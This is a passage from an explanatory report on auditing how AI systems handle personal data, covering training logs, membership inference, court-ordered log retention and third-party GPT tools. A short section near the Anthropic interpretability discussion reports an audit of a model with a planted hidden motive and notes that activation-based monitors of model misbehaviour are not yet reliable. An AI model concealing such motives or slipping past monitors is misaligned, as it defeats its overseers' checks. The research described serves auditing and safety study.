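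The April run breaks this rule because the shop reused D1 without removing customer 713. The March run complied. The log also shows that M2 started from M1, so both models depend on that customer's orders. The shop now uses M2 for advertising, according to the same log. If the documentation mentions only product recommendations, this deployment is a second deviation, which occurred after training.

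The training event can refer to a dataset version that has its own membership list, so it doesn't need to list 50,000 customers itself. A list of eight million images, with a 32-byte code for each, would take about 256 megabytes, so Everalbum would have needed little storage to keep one.

A usable training log would need at least these fields:

- the dataset version, with a protected list of the records in it and the people they came from
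- the purpose stated when the company collected each record
- the version of the selection script and the consent settings it read
- the start and end of each run, the model it started from and how much of the data it used
- the resulting model and every product that uses it

The list of people is the hardest to get right. Everalbum knew who had uploaded a photo, but the faces in it often belonged to friends and children who had never used the app. Web text is even harder, because a page can mention dozens of people whose names nobody has linked to accounts.

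### Meta's lineage records

Large companies have a different way to follow data into models: data lineage, a record of which datasets, tables and models were derived from which others. Meta has described its lineage system and the controls built on it in a series of articles since 2024, but these articles report no outside test of the system.

Meta's (2025) article on lineage uses the example of people's religious views in Facebook Dating. Meta says it won't use these views to personalise its other products. Its software compares the values that enter a web request with the values that leave it. If "Atheist" goes in and is written to a log, the software records a data flow with high confidence. If two religions go in and only the number 2 comes out, the values don't match, so the possible flow gets low confidence and goes to human reviewers.

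For training, the software reads the job's configuration, which lists the input dataset, the features calculated from it and the output model. This is more reliable than comparing values, because the word "Atheist" won't appear recognisably in a model's weights. Meta also collects signals while jobs run. The resulting graph has billions of connections (Jha and Aydin, 2026, *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*).

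Such a graph could supply the pairs of data and purpose that Basin and colleagues compared with a privacy policy. If the shop had such a graph, it would contain the pair (order, Train Recommendation Model) even if nobody had drawn the training as a business process. But an auditor would also need the time of each connection, because a graph without dates can't show whether customer 713 left before or after the April run.

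Meta (2024) says that combining lineage with audits became unworkable at its size because people still had to check many separate datasets, so it built Policy Zones, which checks data flows as they happen. Engineers label a dataset, for example as messaging data, and anything derived from it must carry restrictions at least as strict. A training job has a "model type", such as a spam filter, that represents its business purpose. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) explains that, for data from its AI glasses, a job starts only if every dataset it uses is permitted for that purpose.

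The stated scale is enormous. In its article on Policy Zones, Meta (2025) says the system controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of consent checks an hour. The same article describes several weak points that matter to an auditor:

- The training check works on whole datasets and doesn't look at individual rows. If an earlier step failed to remove a user who had refused consent, the job could still start.
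- Engineers can override the label that the system infers for a training job.
- A process called reclassification lets data lose its label, for instance after a step that is supposed to make it anonymous.
- Some programs are too opaque for the software to follow. Meta keeps their data separate in the traditional way.

Overrides and reclassifications are legitimate, because a label that spread to everything would soon make the warehouse unusable. They are also the easiest way for a mistaken or dishonest engineer to get data into the wrong model, so an auditor should ask for a complete list of them before examining any ordinary training job.

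The lineage search and the controls depend on correct labels. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which may be a person's age or the time left before a temporary file expires. If the software mistakes a person's age for a technical setting, the search and the controls will be wrong too. Fixed rules classify about 85% of the data in Meta's system, and a language model classifies the rest, which is new or ambiguous. Mislabeling is also a problem when detecting personal data in agents' logs, but here one wrong label can affect every model trained on the table.

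Meta says it measures how much of its data flow the lineage covers but gives no figure, so an outsider can't judge what a missing connection means.

The system would also have done little about Everalbum's privacy policy. If the permitted purpose for photos had been "improve and train our products", the face recognition job would have started normally. Meta's controls enforce the purposes its staff enter, so the staff have to enter narrow ones.

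Few companies could copy this. Meta says that integrating the system took years and that a complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. But a small shop with one recommendation model has a much easier task. It could keep the configuration and membership list of every training run in a folder.

### Testing a model when no log exists

Sometimes the auditor has to check that a model was not trained on certain data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools, but promised not to after talks with the regulator. The regulator says it will work to ensure they keep this promise. If a company's training log is missing or incomplete, or the regulator doesn't trust the log, the auditor has to look for evidence in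 the model itself.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they have never seen. The simplest test measures the model's prediction error on a message and says "used" if the error is low enough. But a common phrase like "see you tomorrow" also has a low error, whether or not the model was trained on it. Stronger tests correct for this by calculating

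Λ(*x*) = P(error | *x* was used) / P(error | *x* was not used)

The tester estimates the two probabilities by training many comparison models, some with *x* and some without it. This is expensive for small models and infeasible for most auditors of large ones.

Researchers often report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this partly to the training method, since a large model is trained on a huge amount of text, most of it only a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did train the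 comparison models, for language models with up to a billion parameters, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Today's leading models are much larger, so these figures may not apply to them exactly, but they give an auditor little reason to rely on a test of a single message.

For example, suppose a test flags 5% of the messages a company used and 1% of those it didn't. An auditor tests 10,000 messages, of which the company used 100. The test will flag about five of the used messages and 99 of the others, so a flagged message has less than a 5% chance of having been used.

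Testing many messages together works better. If the company used none of the 10,000 messages, the auditor should see about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it used 1,000 of them, the auditor should expect about 140 flags, 50 from the used messages and 90 from the rest. That is four standard deviations higher and very unlikely to be chance. The auditor still couldn't tell whose messages were used, but would have good evidence that the company broke its promise.

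This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the 1% false alarm rate. Measuring that rate is hard because it requires a control group of messages that the company certainly didn't use but that are otherwise like the ones being tested. If the control messages are newer, they may mention people and events the model has never encountered, and the older test messages will look "used" for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues found that such differences explained some of the apparent successes of earlier tests. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that testers usually can't establish the false alarm rate at all.

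One of their alternatives is to plant random text in advance. The Irish regulator could generate 1,000 random sentences, send one between test accounts and keep the other 999 secret. Later it would rank all 1,000 by the model's prediction error. If the company didn't train on the messages, the planted sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest error. A poor rank would prove much less, because the company might have filtered out odd sentences, or the model might have learned little from a single one. The regulator would also need the model's prediction probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

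None of these tests would help with the OkCupid photos now, because Clarifai says it has deleted the models that would be tested. Deletion was the right outcome for the people in the photos.

### Training records that an outsider can verify

A company could also make its training log harder to falsify. Before training, it would calculate a hash for every record, combine the hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one hash remained. It would then give that hash to a regulator. Changing any record afterwards would change the final hash.

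The structure, called a Merkle tree, allows short proofs about individual records. For a dataset of eight million photos, the company can prove that one photo was included by supplying 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, without revealing any other photo. If it sorts the records by hash first, it can also prove that an exact photo was absent by showing the two neighbouring entries it would have fallen between. This wouldn't rule out a cropped copy, which would have a completely different hash.

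The final hash doesn't prove that the company trained on that dataset, because the company could register a clean dataset and use another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking this with a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the random choices and copies of the model saved at intervals. A verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the second copy. The verifier can also test whether the model has just become better at predicting the data supposedly used in that stretch, because models temporarily fit recent data unusually well.

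Repeating a few stretches takes much less computation than repeating the whole run but may miss a short violation. If a run has 100 stretches and the company used undeclared photos in one of them, a verifier who repeats five at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. Results also differ slightly between computers, so the verifier has to accept small deviations, and adding a few thousand photos to many millions might change the results too little to be detected.

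The transcript contains all the training data, so the verifier would need access to the photos or messages that the company is supposed to protect. The company also has to record the transcript from the start. A company that trained a model in 2014 without keeping records cannot produce a transcript for it in 2026.

### The public summary under the AI Act

The AI Act requires something much simpler. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a template for this summary in July 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

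In the template, the provider lists the main categories of data, such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, the provider lists the domains it took the most content from. For user data, it states whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other services, and describes those services in general terms.

| What an auditor wants to know | Public summary | Training log |
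|---|---|---|
| Did the provider train on data from its messaging service? | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Which people's messages did it use? | No | Yes, if the dataset has a membership list |
| Had those people objected or deleted their accounts? | No | Yes, if it records dates and settings |
| For what purpose did the provider first collect the messages? | No | Yes, if each record carries its purpose |
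| Which training run used them, and when? | No | Yes |

The summary can still reveal a contradiction between two public documents. If one of the companies that made promises to the Irish regulator listed its messaging service as a source of training data, the contradiction would be clear without an event log. A summary that omitted the service would add no evidence beyond the company's own promise.

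Many of the models in this section would not need a summary, because a model built for a single task, such as recognising faces (Everalbum's) or recommending products (the shop's), would probably not count as general-purpose. An auditor would then have to rely on the provider's internal records or, if the model is high-risk, on the description of training data in its technical documentation.

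## Model internals: personal data that no retrieval step produced

A complete training log would show which data went into a model, but not the answers it later gives users about real people. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, about one such answer.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were invented, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the reply correctly gave his hometown, Trondheim, and the number of sons he has. noyb says the age gap between the sons in the reply is also very close to the real one. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said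 he killed his children*, Holmen worries that some readers will think "there is no smoke without fire".

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, sent Holmen a template answer when he complained. noyb wants Datatilsynet to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate results about Holmen. noyb also suggests a fine. noyb's complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, and doesn't mention purpose limitation.

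Datatilsynet does not appear to have announced a decision yet, and it may take years. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found no recorded step on 1,702 of the days the authority spent on the earlier Xandr case.

### A log without deviations

OpenAI has not published its log of the conversation, but a log like the support assistant's would contain three events: receive, call model, reply. The model Holmen used apparently had no web search, so it retrieved nothing before replying. If the documentation says that ChatGPT answers questions with a language model, all three events match it and fitness is 1.

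A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to calculate from the text so far how likely each possible next token is. OpenAI could log each of these calculations, but every event would be named "calculate next token". No event would be named "read Holmen's record", because the weights aren't divided into records.

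Most of the checks on AI agents would also pass the reply. A monitor that compares outgoing messages with the personal data returned by tools would have no data to compare the reply with, since no tool ran. Elkoussy and Perez's grounding rule would flag the reply, because "Trondheim" and "2020" appear in no tool result. But it would also flag a reply that correctly names the capital of Norway from memory, so it suits only systems that should never answer from memory.

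An auditor who has the reply still can't tell where its true details came from. The model may have reproduced them from a text about Holmen in its training data. It may also have associated his name with Norway and then picked one of the country's largest cities. ChatGPT also has so many users that some of its false stories will match real lives by chance, and those are the stories people complain about.

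### Recall of training text

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measures recall with almost no help from the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, an email header 5,000 times with the "From", "To" and "Subject" fields left blank. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence that was in the model's training data.

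The researchers counted only addresses found in the training data. A model prompted with "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Software that recognises personal data by its format would count the invented addresses too. Few outside auditors could exclude them, because they rarely have the training data.

The wording of the prompt matters as well. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) defines three forms of memorisation according to what the prompt contains:

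| Form | What the prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The text directly before the detail in the training data | The opening of a letter that goes on to give a phone number |
| Associative | Something linked to the person | "What is Jane Smith's phone number?" |
| Extractable | A generic request | "Please list some phone numbers" |

The blank headers test the extractable form, while Holmen's question would test the associative form, where it is easier to mistake a guess for memorized data. If a prompt gives Jane Smith's name and her employer's web domain, a model can construct her correct email address even if the address was not in its training data. This exposes her address just as a memorized copy would, but deleting the address from the training data would not prevent it.

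A company can also add personal data to a model by fine-tuning it, as the online shop might do with old support conversations. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuned models by giving them the text before a personal detail and sampling 32 continuations. How often a detail occurred in the training data poorly predicted whether the model would reproduce it, so the shop could not assume that its model would never reproduce the details of a customer who wrote only once.

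In a small model fine-tuned on financial documents in seven languages, the researchers extracted significantly more personal details in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish. An auditor who tested only the German documents would have underestimated how much could be extracted. Fine-tuning increased the number of extractable details less consistently in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters than in those with fewer than 4 billion.

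### Traits that nobody supplied

Suppose a customer writes to the shop: "Please leave the parcel inside the door, I can't lift anything since the operation and my carer only comes on Mondays." The model can infer that the customer is ill or disabled and probably lives alone. The shop's record of processing lists names, contact details, orders and messages, but not health. The log would show a tool call if the model wrote "disabled" into a customer profile, but if the inference only influences the reply, the log looks the same as for any other request.

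Researchers have studied indirect inference of personal attributes much less than recall. *Position* (2025) found that such inference accounts for 5.8% of published work on privacy risks, and much of that work deals with older technology.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on more than 500 invented social media profiles with posts and images. One model analyzed the text, another analyzed the images, and a third combined their outputs to infer 12 private attributes. The models were faster and significantly more accurate than people. But whoever created the profiles had to include the clues, and real people may leave fewer or misleading ones.

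A name alone gives a model less information. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. Staufer and Morehouse used it to examine eight models. In studies with 458 participants, GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy, according to *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that GPT-4o had stored 11 facts about each person, because a first name often reveals gender and a surname often suggests a language. For a feature with two equally common values, 60% is also only slightly better than chance.

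An assistant can also reveal personal data to other people indirectly. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether the recipient of an assistant's message can infer a sensitive attribute of the user that the message doesn't state. For example, an assistant declining a meeting might write that its user is never free on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings and can't travel far from a hospital. Many recipients would guess that the user has dialysis, although the message doesn't mention it and may not be labelled as health data.

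### Whether the weights contain personal data

Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) summarises two of its reasons: the models don't store full sentences about people, and training turns personal data into "abstract mathematical representations" that lose their reference to specific individuals. In this view, people have rights over the training data but not over the model.

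The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) reports that the board said a model trained on personal data cannot automatically count as anonymous. Some models could still be anonymous, but a company can't rely on the Hamburg argument alone, and neither document binds a court.

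The Hamburg argument is right about how models store text, but it proves too little. A compressed photo doesn't contain a face in any readable form either, yet anyone with the right software can display it. Whether people can get the data out seems a better test, and Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, builds a definition on it. It represents a fact as

(*h*, *p*, *v*)

where *h* is a human, *p* a property and *v* its value, such as (Holmen, hometown, Trondheim). The fact counts as personal data in the model if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it, the person is identifiable, and the means of recovering it are reasonably likely to be used.

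The definition fits the 374 email addresses well but not (Holmen, convicted of, murder), which is not a fact and which the model probably never learned. False statements about an identifiable person can still be personal data, since otherwise the GDPR's accuracy rule would have nothing to apply to. noyb can therefore object to the reply even if the weights contain nothing about Holmen. Its request to fine-tune the model is harder to justify in that case, although fine-tuning might still be the only practical way to stop the model from repeating the story.

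The analyst has to take a position in this dispute before running a conformance check, because it determines which steps the normative model includes. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model on a customer's conversation and then deletes the conversation after 30 days, as promised. If the weights contain no personal data, the delete event matches the documentation and nothing more is required. If they do contain some, the normative model needs another step, such as retraining or deleting the AI model, and the check on the same log reports a model move for the missing step.

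### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. If software could translate these into words, auditors might be able to add the missing events to the log, such as "infer that the customer is disabled".

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that make the rebuilt activation *ĥ* closer to the original. The researchers measure success as

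FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their explanations reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a trait could still be hidden in the part that the text doesn't capture.

The explanations reveal inferred traits, such as a user's gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. An ordinary log would have shown only the odd reply, but the explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

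The explanations also contain false claims at a substantial rate, which longer training didn't reduce. General themes are more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation correctly identified the dynasty but named a source that the text never mentions. An auditor could therefore trust "the user has a health problem" more than "the user has diabetes", especially if the claim recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Logging every claim would create a new store of sensitive guesses about customers, some of them false, like the story about Holmen.

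An explanation that mentions a trait also doesn't prove that the model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of question by editing an explanation. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. An auditor could edit "disabled" in the same way and see whether the shop's assistant offers a different refund, but this experiment wouldn't be a record of what happened in a customer's original request.

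The method is also impractical to run on every token of a long conversation because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). At 300 tokens per activation, explaining a 200-token reply would take 60,000 tokens. Explaining only a sample takes less computation but, as with sampled traces, can easily miss something rare, such as an inferred illness that shows up at only a few tokens.

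In a test audit of a model with a planted hidden motive, auditing agents that could use the method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models fully and towards safety work that will be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Auditors are therefore unlikely to have a complete list of a model's internal steps soon. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey reports progress on these tools but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors also look for misbehaviour by the model, so they may not flag a model that infers a customer's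 illness without stating it, if its developers intended it to do so.

### What output tests can establish

For now, auditors mostly have to ask the model questions and examine the answers. A single bad answer proves that the model can produce it, but a good answer is only weak evidence that it can't, because a model's wording is usually partly random. If a model falsely accused Holmen in 1% of its replies, an auditor who asked 300 times would still have a 5% chance of never seeing the accusation. The result also applies only to the question, model version and settings tested.

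Web search should be off during such a test. noyb accepts that the newer version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story. But a correct answer may show only that the search found a good page, and the model might still invent a crime without it. In ordinary use, however, search makes an audit easier because it adds a retrieval event to the log, and an auditor can compare the reply with the pages found.

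To separate learned facts from guesses, the auditor needs a control group, such as the invented names that Staufer and colleagues included. If a model places invented Norwegians in Trondheim in 5% of its replies but places Holmen there in 60%, it has probably learned something about him. If his rate is also 5%, the match in the complaint was probably luck. This comparison wouldn't identify the text that the model learned from, and membership inference is too weak to do so for a single document.

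To test whether an inferred trait affects decisions, the auditor could send the shop's assistant many pairs of refund requests that are identical except that one includes the sentence about the operation and the carer. If the requests that mention the operation get smaller refunds, the shop has a problem, whatever the model inferred. If the refunds are the same, the model may still have inferred the disability, but the inference had no measurable effect on the refund decision.

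Datatilsynet would need such tests if it ordered OpenAI to fine-tune the model. It would have to ask about Holmen before and after the change, in several languages and wordings, because a model that has learned to answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly might still give the old story when asked whether he has a criminal record. The "before" test requires the model that gave the original answer, so OpenAI would have to keep a copy until the case is over.

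## Hosted models and third-party tools: where the customer's log ends

Datatilsynet could at least order OpenAI to keep a copy of the model that accused Holmen, but ordinary customers have no such power over their AI suppliers. Many use a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers, receives text over the internet and sends back a reply.

If the online shop's support assistant uses a hosted model, the shop's log records when the customer's message went out and when the reply arrived. In between, the vendor's software may store the message, scan it for abuse or send it to another company's data centre. Later, an employee may read it or a training job may copy it. The shop's log contains none of this because it happens on other companies' computers, which the shop's distributed traces normally don't cover.

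If the vendor promises to delete each message after 30 days, the customer's log can't show whether it does. The alignment will contain a model move for every request if the analyst adds the deletion step to the normative model, and every request will pass if the analyst leaves it out. In 2025 a US court order stopped deletions of this kind at OpenAI for months.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

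The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI quotes that wording in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to save possible evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*.

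OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the products affected and the company's normal deletion rules. Other companies' software, such as the shop's assistant, uses OpenAI's models through its API.

| Product | Normal deletion | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Administrators set how long to keep chats; deleted ones go within 30 days | No |
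| API | After 30 days | Yes |
| API with a Zero Data Retention agreement | OpenAI never stores the text | No |

The court confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. Claims Journal (2025) reports that on 3 June OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to set the order aside. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order.

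In October OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The stored data probably begin in April because a chat that a user deleted in mid-April was still awaiting permanent removal on 13 May.

OpenAI also said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations, but customers cannot check this.

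Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that a later order in the same case required OpenAI to hand over 20 million other conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The order did not affect business and API customers. For everyone else, a chat about a recipe or an illness could become evidence in a copyright case without any change to the user's own records.

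### Why the shop would not have noticed

Suppose the shop's assistant used the API without a Zero Data Retention agreement. Requests on 1 March and 20 May 2025 would both have left the events "call model" and "reply" in the shop's log, so their traces, alignments and fitness would have been identical. OpenAI would have deleted its copy of the first request by the end of March, but it would have kept its copy of the second past 19 June, when it would normally have deleted it.

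Users of ChatGPT couldn't have noticed either, because chats they deleted still disappeared from their accounts immediately. The order stopped only the permanent deletion that normally follows within 30 days.

Even with a perfect log of OpenAI's servers, an analyst would have got different results from the two companies' documents. A normative model built from OpenAI's rules would have shown no deviation, because those rules allow OpenAI to keep data longer when the law requires. The shop promises erasure within 30 days in its record of processing, with no such exception. Every request affected by the order would have deviated from that promise, though the shop had changed nothing. The Decoder reported that some companies thought OpenAI might be in breach of contract.

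The shop could have learned of the order from the news or from OpenAI's post of 5 June, but not from its log. An auditor should therefore give steps that happen at the vendor a separate status, such as "not observable", and leave them out of the fitness score. The auditor can record next to each step what the shop relies on instead, such as a contract clause, and when somebody last checked it.

### A discovery that matched a customer's work

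Everyone agrees on what OpenAI did in the court-order case, but in a dispute that began in September 2026, nobody outside the vendor can tell whether it used a customer's data.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The DNA beside the enzyme's gene contains a long series of repeats, whose layout resembles part of CRISPR, which scientists use for gene editing. Nobody knows yet what the new system does.

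Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing the results. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept parts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

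Mestre had earlier told The New York Times that he worried Anthropic had trained later models on what his team shared. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes that interview and Anthropic's reply. The company said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, told the Times that many researchers knew about these systems. If so, Claude or the people directing it could have learned of them without seeing Mestre's conversations.

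Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. This is consistent with the company's denial, since the team could train Claude on other material, but an auditor would want to see which data the team can open.

The shared work was about viruses, so the GDPR's rules on personal data would mostly not apply, but the evidence problem is the same as with a customer's address. Mestre can export his chats and prove what he told Claude and when, but his records end with Claude's replies.

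### Records that could settle the dispute

There are several ways in which the two findings could have come to match, and each would leave different records:

| Possible explanation | Records to examine | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained a model on his chats | List of training data for the model used; his account's training setting and its dates | Anthropic |
| Employees read his chats | Access log for stored conversations | Anthropic |
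| Employees steered the agents towards these enzymes | All drafts of the instructions; full records of the agents' sessions | Anthropic |
| The agents opened his files during the search | Agents' tool calls; access records of the connected services | Anthropic, Google, Slack |
| The agents found the pattern independently | Full records of the agents' sessions; a repeat of the search | Anthropic, outside testers |

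In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that extensions let Claude reach parts of his research environment, including project files in Google Drive and messages in Slack. Access through these services may be the easiest explanation to test, because two companies other than Anthropic may have recorded it. If their logs are complete and show no access to his files during the 21-hour search, the agents did not open them there in that time. Claude could still have read the files earlier, when Mestre asked it to, and the stored conversations could then contain their contents.

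The session records would also be useful. According to Anthropic's technical report, there were 949 sessions, and the search ran without human intervention until the agents delivered their written reports. An auditor could look at what the successful agent was told, which data it opened, and whether it mentioned the repeats before seeing any DNA that contained them. If it did, the idea came from its instructions or training.

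Someone could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his work. If the older model found the same pattern, the discovery did not require his chats. A failure would prove little, because older models are usually weaker and a second search may take a different path by chance. Testing the model itself for traces of his drafts would also prove little, because membership inference is unreliable for single documents.

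Anthropic has denied the first two explanations, and an auditor can test them only against Anthropic's own records. A record of training on Mestre's chats would refute the denial. Finding no such record would support it only if the auditor had independent reason to think the training log was complete.

### What third-party tools say they collect

A hosted assistant may also pass data to companies that the customer has never dealt with. OpenAI lets outside developers build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. Some GPTs contain Actions, tools that send data to servers outside OpenAI. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examines about 119,000 GPTs, collected in May 2024, and the 4,592 different Actions in them. Only 4.6% of the GPTs contained an Action, but 82.9% of the Actions came from a developer other than the GPT's own.

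The researchers didn't need access to anybody's log. Each Action comes with a specification that describes its inputs in ordinary language, so that the language model knows what to send. The study worked in three stages:

1. People labelled 1,000 input descriptions by hand and used them to develop a list of data types, such as "email address". The final list has 145 types.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the remaining descriptions to these types. Three reviewers checked 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions and found about 92% of the types correct.
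3. A language model picked out the sentences about data collection in each Action's privacy policy and compared them with the Action's data types, one by one.

The disclosure of each data type received one of five labels. It was "clear" if the policy named the data, "vague" if the policy covered the data only in broader terms, "omitted" if it didn't mention them, "ambiguous" if it contradicted itself, and "incorrect" if it said the data weren't collected.

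Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. For most data types, the collection was usually not mentioned at all. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had at least one that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, although OpenAI prohibits collecting them.

One GPT in the study suggests healthy recipes. Its recipe tool receives the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while its advertising tool receives the user's entire message. If a user mentions a heart condition when asking for a low-salt dinner, the advertiser learns about the condition.

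The 5.8% is sensitive to labelling mistakes, because one wrong label can stop an Action from counting as fully disclosed. If each input has an independent 92% chance of being labelled correctly, an Action with five inputs has only a 66% chance of having all five right. The rule for combining labels can instead raise the figure. When several sentences in a policy applied to the same data, Wu and colleagues kept the most favourable label, so a policy with one accurate sentence and one false one could still count as clear.

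The study compares two documents, as Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt's policy check does. It can show that a tool requests an email address its policy doesn't mention, but not how often the tool receives one or what its developer does with it. Some lists of recipients are also incomplete. Wu and colleagues found two Actions that could load other tools while running. One of these Actions, from the automation company Zapier, offers thousands of tools.

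*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) made a similar comparison for 5,498 apps that used third-party services, covering 32 types of sensitive data. It found excessive collection more often among lesser-known tools. An auditor with little time should therefore start with lesser-known suppliers.

Both studies describe the GPT market of 2024. Many agents now reach tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which each tool also describes its inputs. Researchers could use the same method on these servers, but the 5.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for them, because they have different developers and may have no privacy policy to compare.

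How much the shop can log depends on who calls the tools. If the shop's own software makes each call, the log can show that a customer's address went to a delivery company. If the vendor's platform makes the call, the shop's log may contain only "call model" and "reply", even though the delivery company received the address in between. The shop can avoid this gap by making the calls itself, but its log still won't show what the delivery company does with the address afterwards.

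### Audit rights under Article 28

Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data on the shop's behalf is a processor. Article 28 requires their contract to let the vendor use the data only on the shop's documented instructions. The vendor must also give the shop all the information needed to show compliance and allow audits, including inspections, by the shop or an auditor the shop appoints.

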